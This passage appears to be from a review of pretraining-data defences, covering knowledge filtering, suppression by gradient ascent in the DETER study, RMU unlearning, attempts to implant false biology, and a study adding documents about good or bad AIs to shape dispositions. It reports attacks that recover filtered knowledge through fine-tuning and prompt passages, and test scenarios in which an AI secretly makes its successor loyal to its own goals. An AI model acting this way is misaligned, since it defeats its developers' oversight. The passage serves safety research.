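The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a passage in the prompt.

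The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the last part of pretraining. This gave little or no extra protection and often raised scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the texts taught the models enough about the subject to guess better. Each document also contained its own errors, so together they didn't describe a consistent alternative. Slocum and colleagues, who succeeded in implanting false beliefs, had many documents support the same claim. A developer who wants to correct a myth has an advantage, since true documents about a subject usually agree with one another.

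### Training against the content during pretraining

Negative examples may work better if the model sees them while it is still learning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are:

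$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla \ell(\text{kept text}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\, \nabla \ell(\text{medical text})$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. The step on the right makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did without this fine-tuning. For comparison, they applied a common unlearning method, RMU, to the filtered model after pretraining. RMU pushes the model's internal representation of unwanted text towards a random direction. They also tried removing individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. The table shows the results for the largest models.

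| Method | Medical tokens needed | Relative to document filtering | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 0.59 |

Training against medical text during pretraining made the model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, and about 14 times as hard as unlearning afterwards did. The advantage over filtering was only threefold in the smallest models and grew with model size, though the largest models used slightly different settings. Training against medical text also damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than RMU or token filtering did.

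This is one of the strongest results in favour of negative examples, but two effects could explain it. The filter left some medical knowledge in the text, and suppression may have kept the model from learning it. Suppression also made the model actively bad at medicine, which an attacker had to undo first. Both effects would increase the retraining needed, but only the first would mean that less medical knowledge remained.

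Glarou and Jaggi also tried six other ways of suppressing the content in their smallest models. Some trained the model to predict something else in place of the medical text, such as a weaker model's predictions. None offered a better balance between resistance to retraining and general ability than training against the text. In *LUNE*, by contrast, replacement answers worked better than gradient ascent. The difference may arise because pretraining continually trains the model on good text, so the suppression steps don't have to supply an alternative. An unlearning method used after pretraining lacks that good text unless its own training data include it.

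In *DETER*, filtering alone failed after only 100,000 tokens of retraining, although in *Deep Ignorance* it had largely held for 300 million. The two studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of specific facts, while *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends partly on their vocabulary and style. A model can learn these from 100,000 tokens, even though that is too few to teach it much medicine. The models in *DETER* were also much smaller and had far less medical knowledge to regain. Even with suppression, retraining succeeded after about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the pretraining amount.

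### Changing how the text portrays AI

For harmful dispositions, adding good text to the pretraining data may work better than removing bad text. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the pretraining text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text, another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, and others on ordinary text plus generated documents about AIs that behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the total.

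The researchers tested the models on scenarios with two options. In one, an AI designs its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. All the models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often they chose the bad option.

| Pretraining text about AI | Base model | After SFT and DPO | The same, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
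|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad AIs added at the very end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Good AIs added at the very end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

Adding stories and articles about good AIs worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and most of the difference remained after SFT and DPO. The improvement also extended to 1,503 questions for which nobody had generated matching documents, where the base model's rate fell from 39.6% to 5.9%.

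SFT and DPO together barely changed the model that had seen ordinary text. But most of the safety examples in the SFT and DPO data concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, not an AI's own ambitions. The experiment shows that general safety training can leave a disposition from pretraining in place. It doesn't show that well-chosen demonstrations would fail to correct it. The rates were also measured after both stages, so they don't separate the effect of good examples from that of preference pairs. OLMo 3 7B scored 13.6% without any of the added documents. The researchers copied its post-training recipe but left out the final reinforcement learning, so better pretraining or further reinforcement learning may achieve a similar result.

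It is hard to explain why the model that had seen documents about bad AIs throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the one that had seen ordinary text. Perhaps it had learned to recognise bad conduct clearly enough for later training to target it. When the same kind of document came only at the end, the model behaved worse than the one that had seen ordinary text, so the order of training may matter as well as the content.

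The researchers trained the models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions to see whether they would revert to their earlier behaviour. The rates stayed roughly where SFT and DPO had left them. This is evidence against the idea that models naturally drift back to what they learned in pretraining, at least for this kind of further training. But the good documents did not reliably protect against harmful training. Every model became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

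Adding documents about good AIs lowered average scores on general benchmarks by two to four percentage points. General fiction about friendly AIs worked much less well than documents about situations like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories, possibly because their models were better able to apply a story's lesson elsewhere.

### What filtering misses

Filtering has to happen before the model learns the content, so it can't repair an existing model. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost about $35,000 to train from scratch. A leading commercial model would cost far more. Adding good documents at the end of pretraining is much cheaper, because a developer can start from an existing base model.

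Filtering also removes useful text. The filter for discussion of AI flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including technical articles that only mentioned machine learning. In *DETER*, filtering out medicine also weakened the models' knowledge of biology. The filter's mistakes affect the suppression method too. If the filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it as usual, and the suppression steps never train against it.

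Filtering may also work better for removing knowledge than for removing dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which removing toxic and harmful text sometimes made models less resistant to attack after safety training. They suggest that a model needs precise facts, found in relatively few documents, to give dangerous technical help, but no special facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. If so, filtering out examples of such behaviour doesn't remove the tendency, and may leave the model less able to recognise what it should avoid.

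The most basic limit of filtering is that someone has to know what to remove. O'Brien's team could build a filter for dangerous biology because experts had already collected papers on the subject. Nobody has such a collection for the falsehoods that a model learns without anyone noticing. Writing demonstrations and preference pairs also requires knowing what to correct, but a developer can still write them after a user discovers the error, when it is too late to filter the pretraining data.

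Filtering is often a poor choice even for a known myth. Pages that debunk the gum myth also repeat it, so a filter would probably remove them too. The model might then know neither the myth nor the correction. A worried parent who mentions the seven years could mislead it more easily, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* readily used information in their prompts.
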